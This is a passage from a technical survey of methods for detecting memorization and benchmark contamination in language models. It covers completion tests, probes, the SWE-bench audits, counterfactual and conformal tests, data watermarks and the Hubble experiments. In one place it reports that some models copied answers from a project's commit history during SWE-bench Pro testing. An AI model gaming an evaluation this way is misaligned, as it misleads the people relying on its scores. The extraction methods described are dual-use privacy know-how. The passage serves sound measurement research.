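The flag rate depended heavily on how much text was left to complete. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct triggered a flag on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. The three other families triggered no flags on endings of at least 25 words. Endings of eight words or fewer accounted for between 49% and 73% of each model's flags.

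With an 80% prefix, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of the AIME results across all seven models, and 6.2% of the 2026 results alone. The last fifth of such a problem is often just a request such as "Find m+n". Prefixes of 40% and 60% produced no exact matches on AIME problems. The sample is small, though, and the 6.7% in the table is four problems out of 60.

Anand had predicted that phrasing common to many problems would explain at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500, but it explained only 21%. More often, the beginning of a particular problem determined its end, for example when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. Other models can complete such a problem too, which is why comparing model families removes most of the flags. If several families trained on the same problem, the comparison also removes correct flags, and the study could not measure how many.

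The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had completed 54.6% of the problems. After the comparison with other families, only 1.6% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results were still flagged. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems but not the advantage it got from training on them. Anand treats this as only a possible false negative, because nobody has shown that the advantage survived.

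For Olmo 3, Anand searched the published training data of its predecessor. The test flagged one of the 28 problems (4%) that had a 15-word run in the web portion of that data, and 16 of the 163 (10%) whose run didn't appear in it. If the flags reflected memorization, the first rate should have been higher than the second. Olmo 3's own data may differ, so this isn't a direct measure of the test's errors, but predictable endings would explain the pattern better than training on the problems would.

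Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60% and endings of at least 15 words, far below the 37 words that extraction studies usually require. Benchmark questions are often too short for the stricter rule. Half of the MATH-500 problems have no more than 11 words left after a 60% prefix. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can instead hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it, an approach Braun credits to Chunyuan Deng and others. The question rarely determines the wording of a wrong option, though it usually determines the correct answer.

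### Probing the model's activations

A model may retain some trace of a question that it can't recite. Activation probing looks for this trace in the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes while processing a text. The tester trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to separate suspect questions from unseen ones. Like other forms of membership inference, the probe can therefore use any difference between the two groups.

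An earlier probe by Zhenhua Liu and others reached an AUC of about 0.70 on WikiMIA, where members and non-members come from different years. They also tested it on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on test questions. In that test, members and non-members came from the same benchmark, and the AUC was 0.54 for questions that appeared once in the training data and 0.52 for those that appeared twice.

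Braun's August 2026 study tries to separate memorization from such nuisance factors. The probe uses only activations from the question, because activations computed after the answer could reveal that the model is good at the problem, whatever the reason. Braun gives no verdict if a second classifier, which has no access to the tested model, can also tell the two groups apart.

Subtracting the second classifier's accuracy from the probe's is not a reliable correction. In simulations without contamination, it produced false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many text features the second classifier used. More features made that classifier less accurate, so the probe looked better by comparison. Braun instead examines how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The baseline comes from two groups of unseen questions that differ on the surface about as much as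 the suspect and unseen groups do. Shuffling the labels "suspect" and "unseen" many times then gives a p-value.

On WikiMIA, the second classifier was right about 86% of the time, so the result was inconclusive. On four comparisons of training and held-out text from the Pile, that classifier did no better than chance, and the probe detected nothing. The hardest test used a model with 1.4 billion weights that Oren and colleagues had trained on randomly selected questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Braun tested questions with 7 and 50 copies, using either the full record or only its opening.

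One of these four tests, for seven copies, gave a p-value of 0.0075, but the tests for 50 copies found nothing significant, which is the opposite of what memorization should produce. The calculation also treated the baseline as exact. When Braun re-estimated the baseline from different random splits, it varied more than the statistic did under shuffled labels. Allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reports no contamination in any of the four tests.

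The model had trained on the questions, so these are missed detections. Plain loss did much better on heavily repeated MMLU questions in the spiking experiments. The results are not directly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ, but they give little reason to expect a probe to find contamination that simpler scores miss.

### Why detection weakens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers usually train them first with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's successful attempts at problems more probable. Outsiders who suspect contamination may have the test questions and answers, but not the worked solutions that the developer used.

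Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods under these conditions. They trained models on a random half of each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, together with solutions from a stronger model, and used the other half as non-members. The detectors scored eight of the model's own responses to each question. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The likelihood-ratio attack compares the model with a reference model.

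| Training | AUC, likelihood-ratio attack | AUC, plain loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that includes test questions | 0.89 | 0.75 | 47.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on other problems | 0.80 | 0.61 | 45.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning | – | – | 40.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect but preserved most of the advantage it gave the model. After 156 steps, detection using plain loss and similar scores was close to chance. Additional fine-tuning on clean data did not have this effect, so forgetting alone does not explain the drop in detection.

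Wang, Li and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. Their analysis suggests that clipping lets the loss on correct solutions fall further for unseen questions, where it was already higher, which narrows the gap between seen and unseen questions. The AUC of plain loss fell by 0.14 with clipping but by only 0.02 without it.

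They also contaminated four finished reasoning models by fine-tuning them on test questions with worked solutions as a last step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The likelihood-ratio attack had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.66 on the four models, averaging 0.60, and most other methods were closer to chance. Some of the variation is noise, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

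In this second experiment, the models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half they had trained on. They seem to have learned an approach that carries over to similar problems, more than the wording of particular solutions. A test that compares seen and unseen questions will then find little difference, even though training on the benchmark raised the score.

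### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

The most prominent contamination case of 2026 relied on extraction. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives the evidence for the company's decision to stop reporting the score.

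OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the task description never clearly specified. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then ran a systematic search. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution. GPT-5 then questioned three other models for up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not told the other model too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

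These examples aren't equally strong evidence of contamination. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of the description, the corrected code and the line numbers of the change. The prompt can't have supplied that information, so this is strong evidence that the model trained on the fix in some form. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix had removed those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of the software.

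Given part of a task's description as a hint, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that the fix adds, including a condition that was not in the hint. OpenAI describes this as the exact solution, but the model put the lines earlier in the function than the real fix does, and they would work differently there.

None of this shows that a developer trained on the benchmark file, because the projects are public and a model trained on their code and release notes would have encountered many of the fixes. Where the model encountered a fix matters for an accusation of cheating but much less for the score, since a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage either way. OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks produced strong evidence, or how often the procedure would wrongly flag tasks that a model had never encountered.

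OpenAI's case also rested on flaws in the benchmark itself. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the task did not mention. Contamination can help a model pass such tests, since a model that remembers the original fix may know the name.

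OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning procedure had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. The absence of word-for-word solutions is only limited reassurance, because Pro has longer tasks, and longer solutions are harder to reproduce in full.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, this time because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a review judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

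SWE-bench Pro had another problem that is easy to confuse with contamination. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original set-up let models read this history during the test. The centre hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. A model can copy an answer this way without having memorized it, so no test of its training data would detect the problem.

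Artificial Analysis switched to the DeepSWE benchmark, while OpenAI did not name a new replacement. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks.

Other designers keep most of their tasks secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduces 100 programming tasks written by engineers but releases only 24 of them. Nearly half of the tasks come with alternative, lazy or deliberately misleading solutions to test whether the grader classifies them correctly. Keeping the other 76 tasks secret makes them less likely to enter training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for the kinds of flaws that reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

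## Baselines: comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B Instruct, when asked to repeat a text, succeeds about as often with new passages as with passages from its training data. A researcher who tested only the training data could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

Carlini and others knew of this problem when they attacked GPT-2 in 2021. They found no simple change to their definition of extraction that would exclude such prompts, so they used only short prefixes, which still left some false positives. For example, a model that receives "I love you. I love you." tends to keep repeating it, whatever it trained on. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also continues a repeated string of nonsense, "green pizza telescope". They argue that researchers can run the same procedure on comparable text that the model never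 trained on, instead of making a special rule for each case, because anything other than training that makes text easy to reproduce will raise the scores of both sets of text.

The comparison fails if the unseen text differs too much from the text being tested. Avi Schwarzschild and others proposed a test that succeeds if a search finds a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model produce that text. As a check, they tried random strings and new Associated Press articles, and the search never succeeded. But they ran this check only on Pythia models, while their main results concerned other models and famous quotations. A 2026 remark by Jalen Brunson was a closer control, and the search found a short enough prompt for it under a slightly relaxed definition of success.

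### Training with and without the text

The most direct baseline is a model that differs only in not having trained on the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define counterfactual memorization as the difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average score on x when x is in the training data − average score on x when it is not

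The score is the share of a text's tokens that the model ranks first, given the real text before each one. If models trained on a private letter predict 90% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the letter's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.50. For a standard legal disclaimer, the two figures might be 95% and 94%, a difference of only 0.01.

The method can use the same set of trained models for every text in a dataset. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so every document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. LiRA also compares models trained on a text ("in") with models that were not ("out"), but to decide whether one further model trained on it.

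In a collection of news pages, an announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and a template notice about stock options scored 0.04. Texts of intermediate difficulty scored highest, because models could predict the easiest texts without training on them and could not learn the hardest ones even after training on them. These scores are a better guide to which texts models memorize than to how much a current model memorizes, because the models had only 112 million weights and passed over their data 60 times, far more than is usual for a large model.

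A low score can also hide memorization if the training data contains near-duplicates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, while others came in five versions, the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. Including a unique record in training lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, while including one of the five versions lowered the loss on that version by only 0.50. Yet the models reproduced answers that had near-duplicates much more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

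Removing one version had little effect because models could learn nearly the same wording from the others. The Dursley sentence would probably get a low score for the same reason if a researcher removed one copy of the novel and left the quotations on the web. If near-duplicates count as members, a fair counterfactual has to remove all of them together. Meeus and colleagues suggest identifying such cases by comparing the influence of the most influential training record with that of the second most influential. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates.

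### Ranking a text among controls

Few people can train hundreds of models to study one, and nobody outside the company can do so for a commercial model. The matched test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead keeps the model fixed and compares different texts. It is a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones:

1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the decoding rule, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate.
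2. Choose N controls. They must be non-members, and the tester must select them in the same way as the candidate, the text under test.
3. Score the candidate and all the controls.
4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

5. Claim memorization if p is no higher than the chosen rate. Otherwise, make no claim.

Suppose a tester scores 999 controls and four of them score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005. The tester can claim memorization at a false-positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%.

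The formula has the same form and reasoning as the one in the order test for benchmarks. A non-member would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Ties count against the candidate, which can only make the test more conservative. Unlike LiRA, the test does not assume that scores follow a normal distribution, so it cannot estimate probabilities smaller than the number of controls allows. With 999 controls, p is never below 0.001.

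The argument depends on an assumption called exchangeability. If the candidate were a non-member, swapping its score with that of any control would have to leave the probabilities unchanged. Several things can break this:

- The controls are harder to predict than the candidate, for example because they cover newer events or use a different style. The test then makes too many false claims.
- The tester chooses the candidate because it scored high, or adjusts the prompts after seeing the scores.
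- Some controls are in fact members, perhaps because a recent article quotes an old one. They tend to score high, so the test misses real memorization.

### What the test found on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia results for OLMo 2 32B come from this test, with 5,000 members and 5,000 controls taken from articles dated 2024. With greedy decoding, a passage either matches or doesn't, so every match gets the same p-value, which Cooper and colleagues call the false-positive floor.

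| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor for 50 tokens is (1 + 1) / 5,001, or 0.04%. Even this is too high, because the one control the model reproduced was actually a member. Neither floor shows which of the members' matches came from predictability alone.

Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of members that pass, and call the result the calibrated memorization rate. With generation probabilities and a false-positive rate held at about 0.1%, it was 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token ones. The rate is lower for short suffixes because the model has to be almost certain to generate one before it stands out from the controls. The greedy rates give the opposite order, with short suffixes appearing to reveal ten times as much memorization as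 long ones.

A few bad controls can greatly change the measured rate. A detailed check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. At the strictest level, where a candidate must score higher than every control, removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

A mismatch in dates could cause the opposite error. The model trained on little or nothing about events in 2024, so articles from that year may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization. The members date from 2021 to 2023, so the gap is much smaller than in WikiMIA. Still, Cooper and colleagues describe their matching as a best effort and accept that some difference may remain. A word-counting classifier like the one that revealed the gap in WikiMIA could help measure that difference.

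Even if the controls match the candidates perfectly, the stated false-positive rate is an average over the sets of controls that a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the true rate for one particular set would fall between about 0.03% and 0.2% in 95% of cases. The rate also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tested 5,000 non-members at 0.1% should expect about five false claims. A tester with 5,000 controls who uses the standard correction for multiple tests could test at most 250 candidates while keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5%.

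The matched test does not fully answer the objection that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised against membership inference. They wanted to know how often a test would wrongly flag a given text across models trained without it. The matched test gives the share of comparable unseen texts that it would wrongly flag for a single model. This supports a claim about randomly drawn Wikipedia passages better than an accusation about a hand-picked one, which may differ from the controls in ways that affect its score.

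### One book and one control

Because a question about a particular book doesn't involve a random sample, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a census. They run the sliding-window test on the whole book, then on a control, a book by the same author that came out after the model's training. They round the control's highest score up to the next power of ten and use the result as the threshold for measuring the tested book's coverage.

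Quotations from older works have to be removed from the control book first, because the model may have seen them in training. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The control's highest score sets the threshold, so one famous quotation could raise the threshold close to 1 and hide almost all the memorization in the tested book. Cooper and colleagues used Claude to search for earlier sources of the highest-scoring passages, and removed a passage only after a person had verified its source.

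The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In the last column, each threshold is 100,000 times higher, to show how much of the coverage depends on passages that barely pass.

| Tested book | Control book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
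| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Almost none | – |

All four tested books were in the training data, but only one window of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, scored above the threshold. Being in the training data is therefore not enough to produce a high result.

The thresholds are very low because a window's probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. A window at 10^−21 has a typical probability of 0.38 per token, since 0.38^50 is about 10^−21. No passage of the control book's own prose was more predictable than that.

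The census does not guarantee a false-positive rate. The conformal test gets its rate from the rank of one candidate among exchangeable controls, but the windows in a book overlap heavily, and even separate windows from the same paragraph are related, so a million windows from one book are not a million independent controls. The threshold is the highest score in the cleaned control book, so no window in that book can exceed it. The false-positive rate could still be above zero, because another book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage.

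Reviews and fan pages can also raise an older book's scores, as in the Leo Osborne example. Pairing books from the same series reduces this problem for Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins, because the old and new books share characters. Some of the problem remains, because reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* also describe events that do not occur in *The Secret of Secrets*. Passages far above the threshold therefore deserve more weight. Most of the coverage of all three memorized books remains at the higher threshold, so passages that barely pass do not account for the results.

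### Memorized text that nobody could extract

For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text passes the comparison with unseen text, but only 12.3% can be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 to have a 95% chance of appearing in that many attempts. The threshold for memorization is about 16 orders of magnitude lower, and 56.2% of the book falls between the two thresholds.

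Because of this gap, Cooper and colleagues' revised definition of extractable memorization has two conditions. A passage must pass the matched comparison, and a stated procedure must reproduce it within a stated number of queries with a required chance of success. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* meets only the first condition. A short phrase can meet the second without passing the comparison. In the Wikipedia experiment, for example, a 10-token suffix with a probability of 0.5 would appear in about half of attempts, but this would not be good evidence of memorization because the threshold set by the controls is 0.95 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

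The second condition depends on the decoding procedure as well as the number of attempts. A beam search that took about as much computation as 20 samples recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. This included 1.8% of the book that ordinary sampling would not have produced within 100,000 attempts. Researchers who report that a passage is not extractable should therefore name the procedure that failed to extract it.

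### Letting chance choose the controls

A tester who matches seen and unseen texts by author or date can always overlook some other difference. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance alone decides which texts the model trains on. The two groups can still differ by luck, but the tester can use statistics to estimate how much.

Some datasets already include a random split, such as the Pile, which holds out a random part of each source for testing. *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data* (Wei, 2026) treats this split as a randomized trial. Wikipedia articles in the training portion appeared about three times during training, while those in the held-out portion did not appear. Wei compared the Min-K% scores of up to 1,000 documents from each portion of all 22 sources, using Pythia 6.9B. The scores were similar for every source,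 which suggests that adding or repeating a single document had little effect on how strongly the model memorized it.

Held-out documents can share a lot of wording with the training data, as Duan and colleagues found for Wikipedia. Comparing training documents with held-out ones measures what one document adds to everything else in the corpus, so near-duplicates reduce the measured difference, just as they reduce counterfactual memorization. A small difference therefore does not mean that the model memorized little of what the training documents contain.

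Developers can create a better comparison by spiking the training data from a pool of texts, as the Hubble researchers did. Each copy in the Hubble corpus went in whole between two ordinary documents. Because chance decides the number of copies, the texts with zero copies serve as controls for the others. The simplest analysis uses this equation:

Y = a + bD + e

In the equation Y = a + bD + e, Y is the model's score on a text, D is 1 if the developers inserted the text into the training data and 0 if they did not, a is the average score without insertion, b is the effect of insertion, and e covers everything else that affects the score. In ordinary training data, famous texts have more copies and may also be easier to predict, so b would mix the effects of repetition and predictability. Choosing at random which texts to insert separates these effects, and b is then the difference between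 the average scores of inserted and omitted texts.

The analysis also assumes that inserting one text does not change the score of another. Two versions of the same biography would break this assumption if one went into the training data and the other served as its control. The developer therefore needs to deduplicate the pool before the random draw. With suitable texts in the pool, the same method can help correct inflated benchmark scores. Its main limitation is that only the developer can use it, and only before or during training.

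### Secret strings planted by a rightholder

Rightholders can't control what a developer trains on, but they can add randomness to their own documents before publishing them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, describe how a publisher could do this:

1. Draw a random string of characters and keep a private record of it.
2. Add the string to every document in the collection, for example in a hidden part of each web page, and publish the documents.
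3. When a suspect model appears, measure its average loss on the planted string.
4. Draw many other strings in the same way, without publishing them, and measure the model's loss on each.
5. Compute the p-value, the share of unused strings with a loss at least as low as the planted one's.

Suppose none of 9,999 unused strings has a loss as low as the planted string's. Adding one to both counts, as in the matched test, gives p = (0 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0001. If the model had not trained on the documents, the planted string would be just another random string, and it would have the lowest loss in about one test in 10,000.

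The unused strings are nearly ideal controls because the publisher was equally likely to draw any of them. The draw is independent of how the developer trained the model, so the false-positive rate holds for the specific model being tested. This is why Zhang, Das and colleagues accept planted random strings as proof.

When the planted string has a lower loss than every unused one, the p-value depends only on how many unused strings the tester drew. Wei, Wang and Jia therefore also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the planted string's loss and the average loss of the unused strings. If the unused strings' losses averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a loss of 5.5 on the planted string would give a Z-score of −5.

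In experiments with small models, planting the same string in more documents made it easier to detect, but going beyond about 200 documents helped little. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because average loss varies less among long random strings than among short ones. A larger training corpus weakened the signal, though it remained strong if the model was also larger.

To test a much larger model, Wei, Wang and Jia used hashes, which are random-looking strings that programs compute from data. People sometimes paste them into posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They found reliable signs that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, had trained on hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its data. The method therefore works better for a newspaper with hundreds of pages online than for a writer with one short story there.

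A visible random string is also easy for a developer's cleaning software to remove. Wei, Wang and Jia tried replacing ordinary letters with identical-looking characters that have different computer codes, but strings from different rightholders who did this interfered with one another. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts in natural prose, which survives filtering better. After the developer trains the model further as a chatbot, the rightholder can check for these facts by asking it questions, without access to token probabilities.

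A positive result from either method shows that the model trained on documents carrying the watermark, but a separate test would be needed to show that it memorized the articles around the watermark.

### Correcting for common suffixes

Sometimes there is neither a planted string nor a good control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes: Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another story, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general English prose and make a more qualified claim. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a check that requires no control text. They keep the suffix and change the prefix:

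ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

The random prefixes come from the training data. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.20 after its own prefix. If its average probability after random prefixes is 0.05, the ratio of the two is 4, which suggests that the name is common. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000, so its probability depends strongly on that prefix. Tiwari and colleagues count a sequence as memorized if both the ratio and the probability after its own prefix exceed set thresholds.

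The experiments used Llama and OPT models, with 5,000 random prefixes for each estimate. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that a probability threshold alone would count as memorized failed the new test. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of them the names of well-known people and places. In a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% also failed.

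To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorization for 50 sequences, retraining a small model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which is encouraging for a method that needs no retraining, but the sample is small. Some agreement is also expected because the retraining data still contained the same suffixes after other prefixes, so both measures give low scores to suffixes that are common elsewhere.

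The ratio cannot replace a matched control, because a suffix can be rare after random prefixes but easy to predict from its own prefix. In an extreme case, the numbers from 51 to 100 are very likely after those from 1 to 50 but very unlikely after a random web page, so their ratio is enormous. Tiwari and colleagues try to allow for predictable text by setting the threshold at the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict. But unless all those sequences have the same ratio, some of them will exceed the threshold. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a fixed false-positive rate.

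The metric can also miss memorized text. A model trained on thousands of copies of a long copyright notice may produce it after many different prefixes. The ratio would then be low, even though the weights encode the notice word for word. The metric is therefore most useful for finding text that a model associates with one context, such as a name that appears in only one document.

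## Different measurements applied to the same text

The tests do not all measure the same thing. When researchers run several of them on the same models, the results mostly rise and fall together as texts become more or less common in the training data. But the tests often disagree about a particular text, and some rank the same texts in opposite orders.

### The Hubble suite

Hubble is useful for comparing tests because Wei and colleagues chose how many copies of each text to insert. The core suite has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion weights), training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and version (standard or perturbed).

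The inserted texts cover all three fields. For copyright, they include passages from popular and obscure public-domain books and from recent Wikipedia articles. For privacy, they include invented biographies, the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights records, and chat logs. For contamination, they include questions from several benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande. In most of the datasets, each text was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

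Wei and colleagues measured memorization in three ways. They computed the model's loss on a text, took whichever of several candidate answers had the lowest loss as the model's choice, and had the model generate a continuation.

With so many texts in one training run, some might have affected the results for others. To check this, the researchers trained three more models, each with the texts for only one field, and the results closely matched those of the full model. Interference did occur in ELLie, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Many of its questions share a first sentence, and the random draw gave those questions different numbers of copies. The perturbed models got more than half of the questions with zero copies right, while the standard models got almost none right, so these questions were useless as controls.

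### What held in all three fields

A larger corpus, earlier insertion and a smaller model all weakened memorization of the copyright, privacy and contamination texts alike. When all copies of a text came in a single quarter of the run, training checkpoints show that scores on Wikipedia passages and news sentences rose as the copies appeared, peaked with the last one, and then declined as the models forgot the texts.

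Hayes and colleagues also found that LiRA was more successful against larger models when models of every size trained on 8.3 million web texts. This pattern disappeared when they increased the data in proportion to model size, as developers often do. The AUC was then highest for a model with 85 million weights and lowest for one with 489 million. Dilution by the extra data may offset part of the effect of size, but Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results and could not fully explain the differences.

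### Where the Hubble results differed

In the earlier result for Wikipedia passages, loss showed an effect at four copies, but exact reproduction showed one only at 16. The reproduction test required a match of 100 tokens.

Suppose four copies of a passage in the training data raise the typical probability of each token from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss per token falls from 0.92 to 0.69, which is easy to detect in an average over many passages. The probability of the whole 100-token continuation increases about five billionfold, but only from about 10^−40 to 10^−30, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the passage.

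An average over a group of texts can reveal an effect that is much too small for a test to identify the individual members. The next table gives membership inference AUCs for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, with the zero-copy texts as non-members.

| Texts and score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure books, loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
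| Obscure books, Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies, loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| MMLU questions, loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions, Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

Texts that appear once in the training data are barely distinguishable from unseen ones, and some of the small difference is due to chance. For the single-copy book passages, plain loss had an AUC of 0.522 even in the standard model, which had trained on none of them. With 16 copies, the 1B model's AUCs were only 0.552 for books, 0.696 for biographies and 0.575 for MMLU. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study based on verified copy counts, argues that whether loss carries any trace of a text is a weaker question than whether the model can reproduce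 it, and more relevant to membership.

Even two scores based on the same probabilities can disagree. Min-K%++ usually did better than plain loss at 4 and 16 copies. But for books, its AUC fell as the number of copies rose from 64 to 256, while plain loss reached an AUC of 1.

#### One biography, several results

Each invented biography gives a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. When the prompt contained all the text before the missing detail, attacks on the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always succeeded once the training data contained 16 copies of the biography. Prompts with only the person's name worked much less well.

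Results also varied with the detail being tested. The models could supply email addresses after every kind of prompt. They could generate the identification code after the full preceding text, but after the name alone they wrote a generic statement about the person. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality and the model had to choose among candidates, it picked the right occupation less than half the time, even with enough copies to be nearly perfect on most other details.

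Such differences do not always come from what the weights encode, since the same model succeeded or failed on the same identification code depending on the prompt. A correct answer is also not always evidence of memorization. The standard models had never trained on the biographies, but they could often give the right nationality from the name.

An 8B model trained on exact copies of biographies and a model trained on paraphrases ranked differently depending on how much of the biography was in the prompt. Given everything except the detail being tested, the exact-copy model always chose the right detail, while the paraphrase model did so 89% of the time. Given only the name, the paraphrase model did better when the training data contained many copies of each biography. Which model leaks more therefore depends on what the attacker already knows.

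Measurements on the chat logs also gave inconsistent results. Crowdworkers had written the chats while playing assigned characters, and the training data contained the chats but not the character descriptions. The models memorized the chats, but when Wei and colleagues asked them to match a username to one of ten descriptions, they did little better than guessing. When asked to match a description to one of ten usernames, their best result was 34%, for chats with 64 copies.

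#### Test questions in another form

Changing the format of the inserted WinoGrande items lowered accuracy, and so did changing their wording slightly. Most items have a twin, a nearly identical sentence with the opposite answer. The models did worse on the twins of inserted items than on unseen items, as expected if they had learned to associate the familiar wording with one answer.

Training on paraphrased biographies taught models facts that they could use in new prompts, but models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions did no better than guessing on the original questions. Measuring loss on the inserted text would not reveal either result.

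### Detected but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues' study of more than 4,000 models includes the largest direct comparison of membership inference and extraction. In that study, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

The comparison used a model with 140 million weights that had made one pass over about 7 million texts. The model was given the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members, and the probability of it producing the next 50 was computed. Of the 713 texts that were members, the easiest to extract had a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt, so a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

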